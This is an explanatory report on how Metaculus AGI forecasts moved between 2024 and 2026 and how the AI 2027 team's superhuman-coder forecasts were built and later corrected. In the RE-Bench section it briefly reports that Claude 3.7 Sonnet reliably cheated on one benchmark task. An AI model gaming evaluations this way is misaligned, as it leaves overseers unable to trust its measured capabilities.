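# Metaculus AGI forecasts and the AI 2027 scenario, April to June 2025

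## What Metaculus and AI 2027 were each trying to date

Metaculus is a website that combines the public's forecasts of an event into a single estimate. Since 2020 it has collected forecasts on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Readers soon compared it with the Metaculus dates.

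One of those readers was Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms put a chart from the scenario's forecasters next to charts from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market that runs largely on play money. Both crowd charts peaked around the end of 2027 and had their midpoint in 2031, while the scenario has superhuman coders in early 2027. Harms thought the timelines were fairly close, but called the comparison "apples-to-oranges" because a superhuman coder and an AGI are different things. How much they differ depends on the exact definitions in each forecast.

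### How Metaculus turns forecasts into a date

Anyone can register on Metaculus and forecast without staking money. Users compete for accuracy rankings, medals and tournament prizes, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. The same piece puts the pooled estimate in the 99.5th percentile of entrants in one large forecasting tournament in 2023 and in the 97.7th percentile a year later.

On a question about a date, a forecaster enters a probability curve over the possible dates. Metaculus builds its community prediction from each person's latest forecast and leaves out bots by default. It ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th one a weight proportional to e^√n. It then takes a median of the forecasts for yes-or-no questions, but averages the curves for numerical ones, including dates. The median date on a question's page is therefore the date by which the averaged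 curve puts 50% of the probability, which may differ from the median of the users' own median dates.

The weights heavily favour recent forecasts. On a question with *N* forecasters, it takes roughly √N new or revised forecasts to shift the estimate by much. With 1,500 forecasters, that is about 39, and the formula gives the newest 52 forecasts half of the total weight. A few dozen people who revise their forecasts after a product launch can therefore move the date even if more than 1,400 others do nothing. Metaculus now also withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster renews it or has changed that setting. Both AGI questions stay open until about 2200, so their forecasts last some 18 years by default.

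A single date leaves out most of the information in such a curve. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 10% in 2028, 8% in 2029, 7% in 2030 and 5% in each year from 2031 to 2035, and spreads the remaining 25% thinly over the decades after that. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median is the end of 2030, when the running total reaches 50%. The interquartile range, the middle half of the forecast, runs from the end of 2027, when the total reaches 25%, to the end of 2035, when it reaches 75%. The distribution is right-skewed, meaning that it peaks early and has a long tail of later dates. Under this forecast, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 75% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of it.

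The Metaculus forecast was also skewed toward later dates. In February 2025, Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,499 forecasters, a median of April 2030, and quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. The upper quartile was eight years after the median, while the lower quartile was three and a half years before it.

### The two AGI questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions on AGI, and people who cite "the Metaculus date" do not always mention which one they are using. The weak AGI question, number 3479, opened on 18 January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date of the first "weakly general" system. A single system has to pass four tests, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

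- **Turing test.** The system reliably passes a conversation test of the kind that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that try to pass as human.
- **Winograd schemas.** It scores at least 90% on a robust set of these puzzles, such as the Winogrande data set. Each puzzle turns on an ambiguous word that common sense can settle: in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the solver has to work out what "it" is.
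- **SAT mathematics.** It reaches the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admission test, from about 2015 to 2020. It works from images of the exam pages alone, and its training data may hold fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems are allowed in training if they are arguably distinct from SAT exams.
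- **Montezuma's Revenge.** It learns this Atari game from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play in real time.

The strong AGI question, number 5121, opened in August 2020. It drops the word "weakly" and sets tests that at least some humans can pass. Manifold runs a market that mirrors it, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with these criteria:

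- **Adversarial Turing test.** The system reliably passes a two-hour test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to try to unmask the machine. One well-designed demonstration is enough.
- **Model car.** Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles on its own a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, in a kit from around 2021, or something equivalent. Again one demonstration is enough.
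- **Broad knowledge.** On the question-and-answer data set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers a wide range of academic subjects, it averages at least 90% and scores at least 75% in every subject.
- **Coding.** It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming exercises. Only one answer per problem counts, so the system cannot generate many programs and have someone pick the best.

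In a February 2026 copy of the question, on Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, the knowledge test still requires a 90% average but no longer requires at least 75% in each subject.

Both questions require one unified system. A developer could not meet the strong criteria by combining specialised programs, one for each test. The system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on a knowledge question, or report its progress and name the parts while it builds the car. The strong question can resolve without anyone running all four tests, through either a credible and confident statement by the developer that an existing system could pass them or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts. The resolution date is the day the developer, or someone else, first publicly describes the system and its abilities.

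### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used to work on governance at OpenAI, and in 2021 wrote a scenario for the years to 2026 that held up well. Kokotajlo wrote the content of *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the development of AGI, and on comments from more than 100 people.

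The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes AI speeding up AI research. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, focuses on building AI that can help with this research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster than it would be without AI. Agent-2 makes it three times as fast in January 2027, and China steals a copy of the model in February. In March thousands of Agent-2 copies help to produce two breakthroughs in how models reason and learn, which lead to Agent-3, the scenario's superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Progress on algorithms becomes only four times as fast, because coding is not the only bottleneck. The company then uses the coders to build training environments for the skills Agent-3 lacks, especially judgement about which experiments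 to run. By the end of 2027 AI exceeds people at every task, and the story splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

The team as a whole never thought a superhuman coder more likely than not by March 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year but that the team's medians were later, and he suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. The method tends to produce a fast story, because the writers asked at each point what would most plausibly come next, and a story built that way leaves out wars, criminal chief executives and sudden laws. Harms compared this to the planning fallacy in building projects: surprises can speed AI up, but they can slow it down by more. If each of ten steps independently has a 90% chance of going to schedule, all ten do so only about 35% of the time, though that path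 can still be more likely than any other single path.

### The superhuman coder and its yardsticks

The forecast behind the March 2027 milestone is in a separate document, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), produced with FutureSearch, a forecasting company. *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that would let an AI company run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each agent would on average complete the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, in any field that its human researchers cover. A company with 1,000 research engineers could run 30,000 agents, each of which would finish in a day coding tasks that take the best engineer a month.

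The speed refers to finished tasks, so an agent that wastes less effort need not think or type 30 times faster. The tasks include implementing experiments but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the "research taste" of a median researcher at a leading company, but left that out of the definition. Their date is for internal development, which the public might learn of months later. It assumes no large catastrophes, serious supply-chain trouble or slowdown imposed by governments or the companies.

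No test measures this milestone directly, so the forecasters leaned on two yardsticks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The time horizon measures an AI's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take humans, not by how long the AI itself works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks and estimated how each model's success rate falls as the human time grows. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

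The success rate matters because the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) stresses. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of just 15 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and added their own requirement that the AI finish the task at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. The difficulty of multiplying the horizon by a given amount also depends on the starting point. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

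RE-Bench, the other measure, is a set of seven AI research engineering tasks, such as writing a script to train a model or making existing code run faster. METR scores humans and AI agents on the same scale. The tasks are open-ended, so further work can raise the score. The median human attempt scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In April 2025 the best AI result was about 0.6, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached using a set-up that makes several attempts and keeps the best. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could too easily succeed by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

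The table sets the superhuman coder beside the two Metaculus milestones.

| Milestone | Requires | Omits | Date that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI question | One system that passes a Turing test, Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics and Montezuma's Revenge | Robotics, programming, any limit on running cost | Public announcement |
| Strong AGI question | One system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, builds a model car, and meets thresholds in broad knowledge and coding | AI research, any limit on running cost | Public description |
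| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, at 30 times the best engineer's speed, with 30 agents per engineer on 5% of the computing budget | Robotics, passing as human, choosing what to research | Development inside the company |

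## How the Metaculus dates moved from April to June 2025

Both Metaculus dates moved later over a period that includes the spring of 2025. The median for the strong AGI question, the one with the model car, was April 2030 in late February, about 2031 in April and June 2033 around the end of October. The weak question's median moved from late 2026 around the start of 2025 to May 2027 in mid-July. Apart from the rough April figure, these readings come from before or after April to June, when the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic released Claude 4. They therefore show the net change across the spring but not the monthly movement.

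### The dated readings

Most of the figures come from stored copies of Metaculus pages. The date an archive puts on a copy can be weeks or months after the capture, so the number of forecasters, which grows over time, helps check the order. In the table for the strong question, two dates come from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Rob Wiblin, 2026), a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and two more come from copies on Longterm Wiki. The figure for April 2025 is the midpoint of the chart that Harms discussed, for which Harms gave only the year.

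Strong AGI question:

| Date of reading | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 1,437 | Metaculus |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | – | – | Wiblin |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 | Metaculus |
| April 2025 | About 2031 | – | – | Harms |
| 29 October 2025 or later | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | About 1,800 | Metaculus |
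| January 2026 | November 2033 | – | – | Wiblin |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | – | – | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – | About 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 or earlier | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | About 1,900 | Metaculus |
| July to October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | About 1,900 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | – | About 1,900 | Metaculus |

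Wiblin's figure of July 2031 for the start of 2025 is compatible with the February median of April 2030. The median fell by 21 months between 22 December and 22 February, and a straight line between those two readings passes through July 2031 about a week into January. Wiblin compared one January with the next, which leaves out the low point in between. When he recorded the episode in January 2026, the median was 28 months later than July 2031 and 43 months later than the February 2025 reading.

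The forecast dates also seem to have started slipping before the second half of 2025, when Wiblin says the mood changed. If the midpoint of Harms's chart was in 2031, the median had already moved later by about nine months or more by April. By the end of October, the lower quartile was two years later than in February, and the upper quartile was seven years later.

Weak AGI question:

| Date of reading | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters | Source |
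|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 | 1,554 | Metaculus |
| 30 December 2024 or 2 March 2025 | 14 October 2026 | September 2025 to May 2029 | 1,581 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 1,663 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 1,674 | Metaculus |
| 29 October 2025 or later | 17 October 2027 | – | About 1,700 | Metaculus |
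| 20 June 2026 or earlier | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | About 1,700 | Metaculus |
| July to October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | About 1,800 | Metaculus |

The weak median moved 142 days later between 21 December 2024 and 18 July 2025. Because 209 days passed in that time, the expected wait still fell from 720 days to 653.

The copy with 1,581 forecasters complicates this because it has two possible dates. A search engine dates it to 30 December, which would mean that the median slipped by 200 days over the next 200 days and the wait stayed at about 21 months. The copy's own stamp is 2 March, which would mean that the median slipped by 200 days in 138 days and the wait grew from 19 months to 21. The forecaster counts fit March better. The question gained about one forecaster every two days from December to July, but a 30 December date would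 require 27 new ones in nine days. That is about six times the average rate, though it is possible because OpenAI had just announced o3.

Some of the delay in the median date would have happened even if nobody had learned anything about AI. A quarter of the probability in the December forecast fell before 10 September 2025, so perhaps a fifth fell before 18 July. A forecaster who knew only that no system had passed the tests by 18 July would remove that fifth and scale up the rest, which would move the median to the old curve's 60% point, probably in the second half of 2027. The actual July median was earlier than that, at the beginning of May. The crowd therefore probably became a little more confident over those seven months that weak AGI was close, even though the median date moved later.

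### Whether a release or the scenario moved the dates

*AI 2027* came out in early April, o3 and o4-mini in mid-April, and Claude 4 in late May. For the weak question, all of these releases fall between the copy with 1,581 forecasters and the July copy. For the strong question, they fall between the readings from February and the end of October, and the only figure in between is Harms's approximate year. To attribute a shift to one release, we would need readings from just before and just after it, with no other important news in between.

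The direction of the change also counts against crediting the scenario or the new models. A persuasive story about 2027 or an unexpectedly capable model should bring the medians closer, but both ended up later. The readings are compatible with a release bringing the date forward for a few weeks before it slipped again, and also with the models disappointing forecasters who had expected more.

New forecasters may have affected the dates as much as new models did. The weak question gained 82 forecasters between the copy showing 1,581 and mid-July, twice the roughly 41 new forecasts needed to shift the estimate much. The strong question gained about 300 between February and the end of October. If the newcomers chose later dates than the existing forecasters, the median would have moved later even if no existing forecaster had changed a forecast. *AI 2027* may have brought some of the newcomers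 to the site, but the counts don't show why people joined.

If o3 moved the Metaculus forecasts, it probably did so mostly before April, because OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, four months before releasing it. The strong median's 21-month fall came in the two months after the announcement. Wiblin attributes the enthusiasm for short timelines in early 2025 to o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

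The closest thing to a clean test came in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5 between two copies of the weak question taken six weeks apart. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes the model as technically on trend but a massive flop in the public imagination. Yet the weak median moved 13 days earlier between the two copies. Only 11 people joined the question in that time, so the estimate may have been slow to react. By the end of October or soon after, the median had moved six months later.

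### Whether o3 was evidence of a faster trend

METR's tests measured the new models more directly. Scott Alexander and the forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that o3 was evidence that time horizons were doubling faster than METR's estimate of every seven months.

Soon after o3's release, METR estimated its 50% time horizon at about an hour and a half, somewhat below the 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues give. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, had a horizon of 54 minutes. If the horizon doubled every seven months, two months of progress would have raised it to only about 66 minutes. *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes o3 as above the long-term trend by a statistically significant margin and puts the doubling time over the previous year at 3.5 months.

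An hour and a half grows to 16 hours in a year if it doubles every 3.5 months, but to only about five if it doubles every seven. The same discussion includes a guess that the faster rate would apply only to well-defined tasks, while progress on more realistic tasks would stay on the seven-month trend. A program can check the results of well-defined tasks, so AI companies can train models on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training rewards the successful ones.

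Claude 4 did little to strengthen the case. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of short LessWrong posts, lists METR's 80% time horizon for Claude Opus 4, the most capable model in that release, as 20 minutes, the same as o3's. GPT-5 then reached two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Compared with tdko's figure of 92 minutes for o3, the 50% horizon had grown by half in a little under four months, or one doubling every six and a half months, which is close to the old rate.

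In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, but added that a one-time jump at o3 followed by normal progress would fit the data as well. He had hoped to learn from 2025 whether much larger training runs would produce very fast progress, and concluded that they had not. At the start of the year he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and after GPT-5 he lowered it to 15%.

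Later data supported Alexander and Wildeford. METR's original report had suggested that the doubling time might be three to five months from 2024 on, but this was based on only six data points. In 2026 METR added longer tasks to its collection, removed flawed ones and estimated the trend again. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* describes the result as confirmation that progress had sped up. The tenfold yearly growth in its title means a doubling about every 3.6 months. But in the spring of 2025, o3 was only one model above the trend line, and the next few months of data were still consistent with Greenblatt's reading.

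A Metaculus forecaster could also accept the faster trend without changing their AGI dates, because neither question's tests include a time horizon. Success on longer coding tasks is only indirect evidence that a robot could meet the requirement to assemble a model Ferrari.

### Why opinion swung during 2025

Wiblin explains the later dates partly by the limits of reinforcement learning, which had made models much better at mathematics and coding, where a program can easily check the answer. Many people in the industry expected these gains to carry over to messier work, because training models to follow instructions had generalised surprisingly well. But as the year went on, it became clear that the new models were still poor at booking a flight or organising an event.

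The gains were also hard to repeat. Wiblin attributes more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to the longer time they had to think about each question. Giving models a minute to think was feasible, but the world did not have enough chips to give them ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary questions. More reinforcement learning could not easily replace longer thinking, because a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right, not which steps mattered. Wiblin cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that this training might be a millionth as efficient in its use of computing power as the earlier method, in which models learn to predict the next word of existing text.

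Older doubts then got more attention. Models impressed people in demonstrations but changed most workplaces very little, and they did not learn a job over months as a new employee does. Sceptics also pointed out again that coding is not the only bottleneck in AI research.

This explanation describes the mood among people who follow AI closely, and Wiblin does not connect it to the reasons individual Metaculus users gave. It fits the weak question fairly well, since that median moved six months later between the end of August and about the end of October, but it fits the strong question less well, because that median had apparently begun moving later by April, when enthusiasm was still high. Wiblin was not very confident in the explanation. AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times before, and each time had found something else to scale up. His July 2026 episode lists, among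 the year's new evidence, that longer thinking time had contributed less than people believed.

### The return to 2030

The mood had started to turn again when Wiblin recorded the first episode in January 2026. In the second episode, he traces the change to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers found in December 2025 could complete substantial projects on its own. However, Wiblin saw no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as learning on the job. METR's time horizons were doubling every four months, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% over the first half of 2026.

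The strong median took months to follow. It was November 2033 in January, April 2033 in late February and September 2032 in mid-March. The copy of the Metaculus page archived on 20 June shows February 2033, but it has only four more comments than the March copy, so the figure is probably from the spring. The date of the next figure, 8 November 2030, is also uncertain because a search engine lists the page under 26 July, while the copy is stamped 26 October. The median therefore fell by more than two years sometime between the spring and autumn of 2026, not necessarily in the five weeks between 20 June and 26 July.

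In early December 2026, the median forecast on *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, only 11 days later than in February 2025. The forecast date was just over five years away in February 2025 and three years and four months away in early December 2026.

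## Why the AI 2027 forecasters gave dates from 2028 to 2033

In April 2025, *AI 2027* gave three median dates for the superhuman coder: 2028 from Nikola Jurkovic, 2030 from Eli Lifland and 2033 from FutureSearch, which pooled the views of three professional forecasters. Each of these all-things-considered forecasts was later than the dates from the same forecaster's formal models. The brackets in the table show 80% intervals, with a 10% chance that the date falls before the interval and a 10% chance that it falls after.

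| Forecast, April 2025 | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | – |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Kokotajlo's median was also 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The team had started writing with an earlier date in mind, and one member wrote in a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that by then it was too late to move the whole story back a year.

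### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler model extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a 15-minute horizon at 80% success and assumed the next doubling would take 4.5 months. That figure is a compromise between METR's long-term trend of seven months, the 3.5 months estimated from its data for 2024 onward, and the 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark.

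They disagreed about how long the horizon has to become. Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months of work, or 240 hours, and Lifland at ten years of work, or 20,000 hours. Going from 15 minutes to 240 hours takes about 10 doublings, and going to 20,000 hours takes about 16. If each doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take 4.5 × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*) months. Counting from March 2025, this gives:

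| Required horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each takes 10% less time than the last | Each takes 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) | 71 months (February 2031) |
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | 73 months (April 2031) | 37 months (April 2028) | 168 months (March 2039) |

Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to doublings that get shorter (superexponential growth, which is faster than exponential) and 10% to doublings that get longer. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. The forecasters took superexponential growth seriously because, for people at least, a two-month project seems only a little harder than a one-month project, while the step from one day to two seems larger. The faster trend since 2024 also supported this view. If growth is superexponential, the required horizon matters much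 less: Lifland's is more than 80 times as long as Jurkovic's but adds only eight months.

Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month tasks in a real company would probably be enough. He raised the requirement to ten years on METR's scale, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work and the people METR timed were competent newcomers to the code, not the best engineers. Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by the same measure, so an AI with a one-month horizon might already automate much of AI research.

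The full model adds about four months for making the AI 30 times faster and cheaper, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than they release. It also assumes that progress speeds up as AI starts to help with research. Lifland expected progress on algorithms to be 8.5 times as fast with a superhuman coder, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. Both attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to growth in computing power. A simulation then draws each quantity at random from its range thousands of times to produce a spread of dates. Lifland's median was August 2027, earlier than all three of his dates in the table, which suggests that the assumed speed-up has a large effect.

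### Adding up the gaps after RE-Bench

Lifland put more weight on the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the only one FutureSearch used, because it lists the individual differences between benchmark tasks and real work. The model starts with the date when an AI averages 1.5 on RE-Bench, roughly what the best human could score with eight hours per task. Extrapolating past scores gave a date in 2026, but the forecasters entered their own 80% intervals: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and FutureSearch, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. They then estimated how many months it would take to close each remaining gap at the 2024 pace of progress.

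| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long software projects with clear instructions and tests | 16 | 18 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Changes of over 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | The same work from a vague description, without tests | 3 | 6 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects whose code has to work together | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
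| Specialisation | The exact projects of leading AI companies | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 agents per engineer, each working 30 times as fast | 6 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything missing from the list | 3 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 33 | 43 | 75 |

The simulation converts these months into calendar time. It shortens them as AI speeds up research, but it also slows the growth in the number of researchers from about 2028 and halves the growth in computing power from 2029. A forecaster who estimates large gaps therefore gets a later date, both because there is more work to do and because progress is slower in the later years.

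FutureSearch expected the time-horizon gap to close sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did. Its late date comes from its longer estimates for four other gaps, which Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* (2025). Together, those estimates are 39 months longer than the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's.

The forecasters disagreed most about feedback, which added 14 months. AI companies train models on scores from human raters, models that imitate those raters, or automatic tests. If a project takes a person six months, Schwarz argued, researchers can hardly build an AI for such projects much faster, because producing an example or checking a result may take six months. Lifland and Jurkovic expected an AI that can finish month-long projects with tests to have most of the skills it needs to work without tests, since large projects already include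 many steps with poor feedback.

Lifland and Jurkovic both had some evidence for a longer gap. Lifland admitted that progress on easily checked tasks kept surprising him, while the practical effects were smaller than he would have expected. Jurkovic compared METR's messier tasks with its tidier ones and found that AI was 15 months behind on messy tasks that take people under an hour and seven months behind on longer messy tasks. Jurkovic still settled on a median of three months, partly because training on easily checked tasks might carry over to the rest.

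FutureSearch added 10 months for unforeseen gaps, mainly because a team of agents has to decide which approach to try, who does what and how to combine the results. It added eight months for engineering complexity. Lifland had treated a larger codebase as two more doublings of about three months each, then halved the total because nothing else about the tasks would get harder. Schwarz thought that very large changes differ in kind from small ones, and that AI companies might have to create artificial examples to train on, which could take a long time to get right.

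The last seven months came from cost and speed. Lifland and Jurkovic relied partly on the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 50-fold a year, while FutureSearch expected about tenfold. A 30-fold price cut takes 10 months at Epoch's rate and 18 at FutureSearch's.

FutureSearch's model gave a median of January 2032, but its all-things-considered median was November 2033. Schwarz attributed the later date mainly to possible government intervention or a geopolitical crisis, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Leading companies might also have problems of their own, or not make superhuman coders their top priority.

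### Lifland's revision of May 2025

On 7 May, five weeks after publication, Lifland revised his versions of both models, mostly in response to suggestions from Peter Johnson. His time-horizon median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and his benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030.

The largest change was to how the models handle diminishing returns. In the new version, each doubling of total research effort to date yields the same amount of progress, so each step takes more work than the last. This added 13 months to the time-horizon median and eight to the benchmarks-and-gaps median. Lifland also made superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, which added another five months to the time-horizon median. The most likely year was now 2027 in the time-horizon model, while 2027 and 2028 were about equally likely in the benchmarks-and-gaps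 model.

### titotal's critique and the coding error

In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the models. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time, and the team replied at length in December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025).

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon at the end of 2028, whether AI starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. titotal saw little reason to give this particular curve so much weight, because other curves fit METR's few data points just as well and lead to very different futures.

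The authors answered that if an AI's horizon were nanoseconds, it would also take longer to double, so the whole curve should move later. They defended the infinite horizon by arguing that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have one, and that the trend can only reach it by becoming faster than exponential. They added that long tasks rely on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which should carry over from one long task to another.

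These arguments support superexponential growth at some point, but not necessarily from time horizons of 15 minutes onward. Lifland guessed that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he agreed that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He still concluded that he should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

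titotal was on firmer ground when running the model backwards from 2025. It implied that in earlier years AI had made research slower than it would have been with no AI at all. The cause turned out to be a coding error. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder makes it 8.5 times as fast. The gains over normal speed are 0.1 and 7.5, and Lifland meant the gain at the halfway point to be their geometric mean, 0.87, for a speed of 1.87. The code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5 instead, which is 3.06. Correcting this moved the median nine months later.

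titotal also objected to how the team had presented its work. A widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* forecast showed a simplified curve that did not come from the model, and the RE-Bench curve had informed the forecasters' estimates without entering the simulation. The authors agreed that they should have explained both more clearly, and found another coding error behind the graph, but they denied misrepresenting the model.

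Corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson, plus a few smaller ones by the team, moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. More broadly, titotal advised making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and not basing life decisions on such models. The authors replied that people cannot avoid guessing about timelines, since someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is implicitly betting on how soon AGI will arrive.

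The 27-month shift is larger than the gap between Jurkovic's and Lifland's final medians, so the model did not justify dates as precise as the ones it produced. Lifland's judgement held up better than his model, since the corrected median ended up close to 2030, the date he had chosen in April. He had chosen it because he expected factors the models left out to cause delays more often than not.

### The authors' forecasts since then

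At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model with a different milestone, the "automated coder". This is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It does not have to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer, and Lifland considers it a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder. His median for it was nevertheless early 2032, so his timelines had lengthened by more than a year since April. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

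Both dates soon moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) gave mid-2028 as his median and mid-2030 as Lifland's. METR's revised data and newly tested models had led Kokotajlo to shorten the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

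The team also compared real progress with the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace.

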